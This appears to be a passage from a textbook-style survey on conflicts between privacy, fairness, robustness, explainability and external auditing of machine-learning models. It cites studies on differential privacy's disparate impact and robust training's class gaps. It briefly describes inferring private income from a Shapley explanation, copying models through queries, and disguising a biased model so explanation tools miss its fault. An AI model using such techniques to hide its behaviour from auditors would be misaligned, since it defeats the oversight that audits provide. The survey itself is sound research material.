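An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it was written for. In the loan example, the applicant's low income had a Shapley value of −4.0 compared with all applicants, whose average income was $30,000. Someone who finds that report and knows that the model gives income a weight of 2 can calculate −4.0/2 + 3 = 1 in units of $10,000, which is an income of $10,000. Companies should store such reports as carefully as the applications.

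### Differential privacy costs small groups most

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that involves chance, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The allowance δ is tiny, often one in a million. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular record was used in training. At ε = 1, including the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. An explanation calculated only from a model with this guarantee keeps the same guarantee for the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover a new applicant's form, which was never in that data.

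The usual method *clips* each record's gradient during training, shrinking it if it is longer than a set limit, and then adds random noise to the sum. Suppose a batch has 250 majority records with gradients of length 3, and 3 minority records with gradients of length 12 because the model still gets them badly wrong. If each group's gradients all point the same way, they add up to a length of 750 for the majority and 36 for the minority. With a limit of 1, these totals become 250 and 3, so the minority's total falls from about 1/21 of the majority's to 1/83. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 is then over a quarter of the minority's total, but only 0.3% of the majority's.

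In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in a training set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500 and measured how differential privacy affected the model's accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Differentially private, ε = 6.23 | 98% | 77% |

The loss was this large even though the privacy guarantee was loose (e^6.23 is about 500). In a test with faces, private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. Only 500 of the 30,000 training pictures showed darker-skinned people.

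Counting a minority group's records several times is a common remedy for underrepresentation, but it breaks the privacy guarantee because it multiplies each person's influence on the model. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a modified training method to prevent the unequal loss of accuracy between groups. Collecting new records from the minority group avoids the conflict altogether, but it means asking more people in that group for their data.

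### Robust training favours the easy classes

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and by more for some classes than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures in each class. The table gives the error rates.

| Class | Clean pictures, ordinary training | Clean pictures, robust training | Under attack, robust training |
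|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked picture in these classes. Robust training improved accuracy on attacked pictures in all of them, but cats gained the least and also lost the most accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Defending a model against adversarial examples can widen the gap between its error rates on different classes. Suppose a model separates two classes by one measurement. The easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that makes the fewest mistakes is at −0.34, where the model gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong. Now suppose an attacker can shift any measurement by 1. That is one standard deviation for the easy class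 but half of one for the hard class, so the best boundary under attack is further from the easy class, at 0.24. On unaltered data, the errors become 1.3% and 18.9%.

Xu and colleagues reduced the gap by giving more weight to classes with high error rates and training them against larger changes. The worst class's error rate under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error on clean pictures rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still found robust models' fairness unsatisfactory after several such remedies. These experiments used CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and cars, so they don't establish that the same problem affects groups of people. A face recognition system could have it if some groups' faces were harder for it to classify.

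### When one remedy helps another

Robust training can make a model easier to explain. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data with one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and a great many that are each only slightly informative. An ordinarily trained model combines the weak features and gets over 99% of its predictions right, but an attacker can reverse all of those features with small changes. A robustly trained model relies on the strong feature instead, so an explanation of its predictions would give one reason rather than a great many tiny ones.

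They found something similar in real pictures, where the pixels with the largest slopes matched what people see much better in robust models than in ordinary ones. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that this match improved only up to an intermediate level of robustness and then got worse. Shokri and colleagues cite work showing that robust training also weakens privacy by making membership inference easier.

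Explanations can help with fairness by exposing a feature the model shouldn't use. LIME did this with the deliberately racist COMPAS model before the researchers disguised the model. This is most useful to a developer who wants to find the fault.

### Do the conflicts persist in larger models?

Most of these experiments used small models, so the same percentages may not apply to a model with billions of parameters. The largest network Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained had 27 million. The attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed mainly concern tables and pictures, with little mature work on language models. Slopes helped attackers less when they copied more complex networks. They can still save many queries, as in a later attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that needed 2.5 million queries with slopes and 20 million without, but few attackers could send millions of queries unnoticed.

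The conflict between explaining a model and preventing copying also arises with the written reasoning of language models. This reasoning is the closest thing the models offer to an explanation, but it is also excellent training data for a copy. When developers hide it to prevent copying, customers cannot see it either.

### Secrecy keeps out auditors as well as copiers

An auditor wants much the same access as someone trying to copy a model, including many queries, exact probabilities and sometimes the parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs deeper access.

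Two of the bias studies support both positions. Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access to commercial face programs, so they could measure the accuracy gaps but not explain them. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the health algorithm's objective, and they traced its bias to the label.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only API access to the most advanced models, at the developer's discretion, and that access to the models' internals, training data or source code is highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It describes the highest level as suitable when a model is far more capable than earlier ones, when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation,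 or when privacy-preserving tools can protect the developer's secrets.

Auditors and developers also disagree about what auditors may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Both companies have secrets worth protecting, but the same control would let them remove passages that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell why a passage was cut.

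In November, OpenAI chose four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to work inside the company. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months there. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

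An AI developer can keep a model secret from competitors and still let auditors examine it. The auditors could work on the developer's own computers and take away their findings but not the model's parameters. Someone other than the developer could settle disputes about what to publish, much as a court or regulator rules on trade secrets under the EU judgment in the Austrian credit case.
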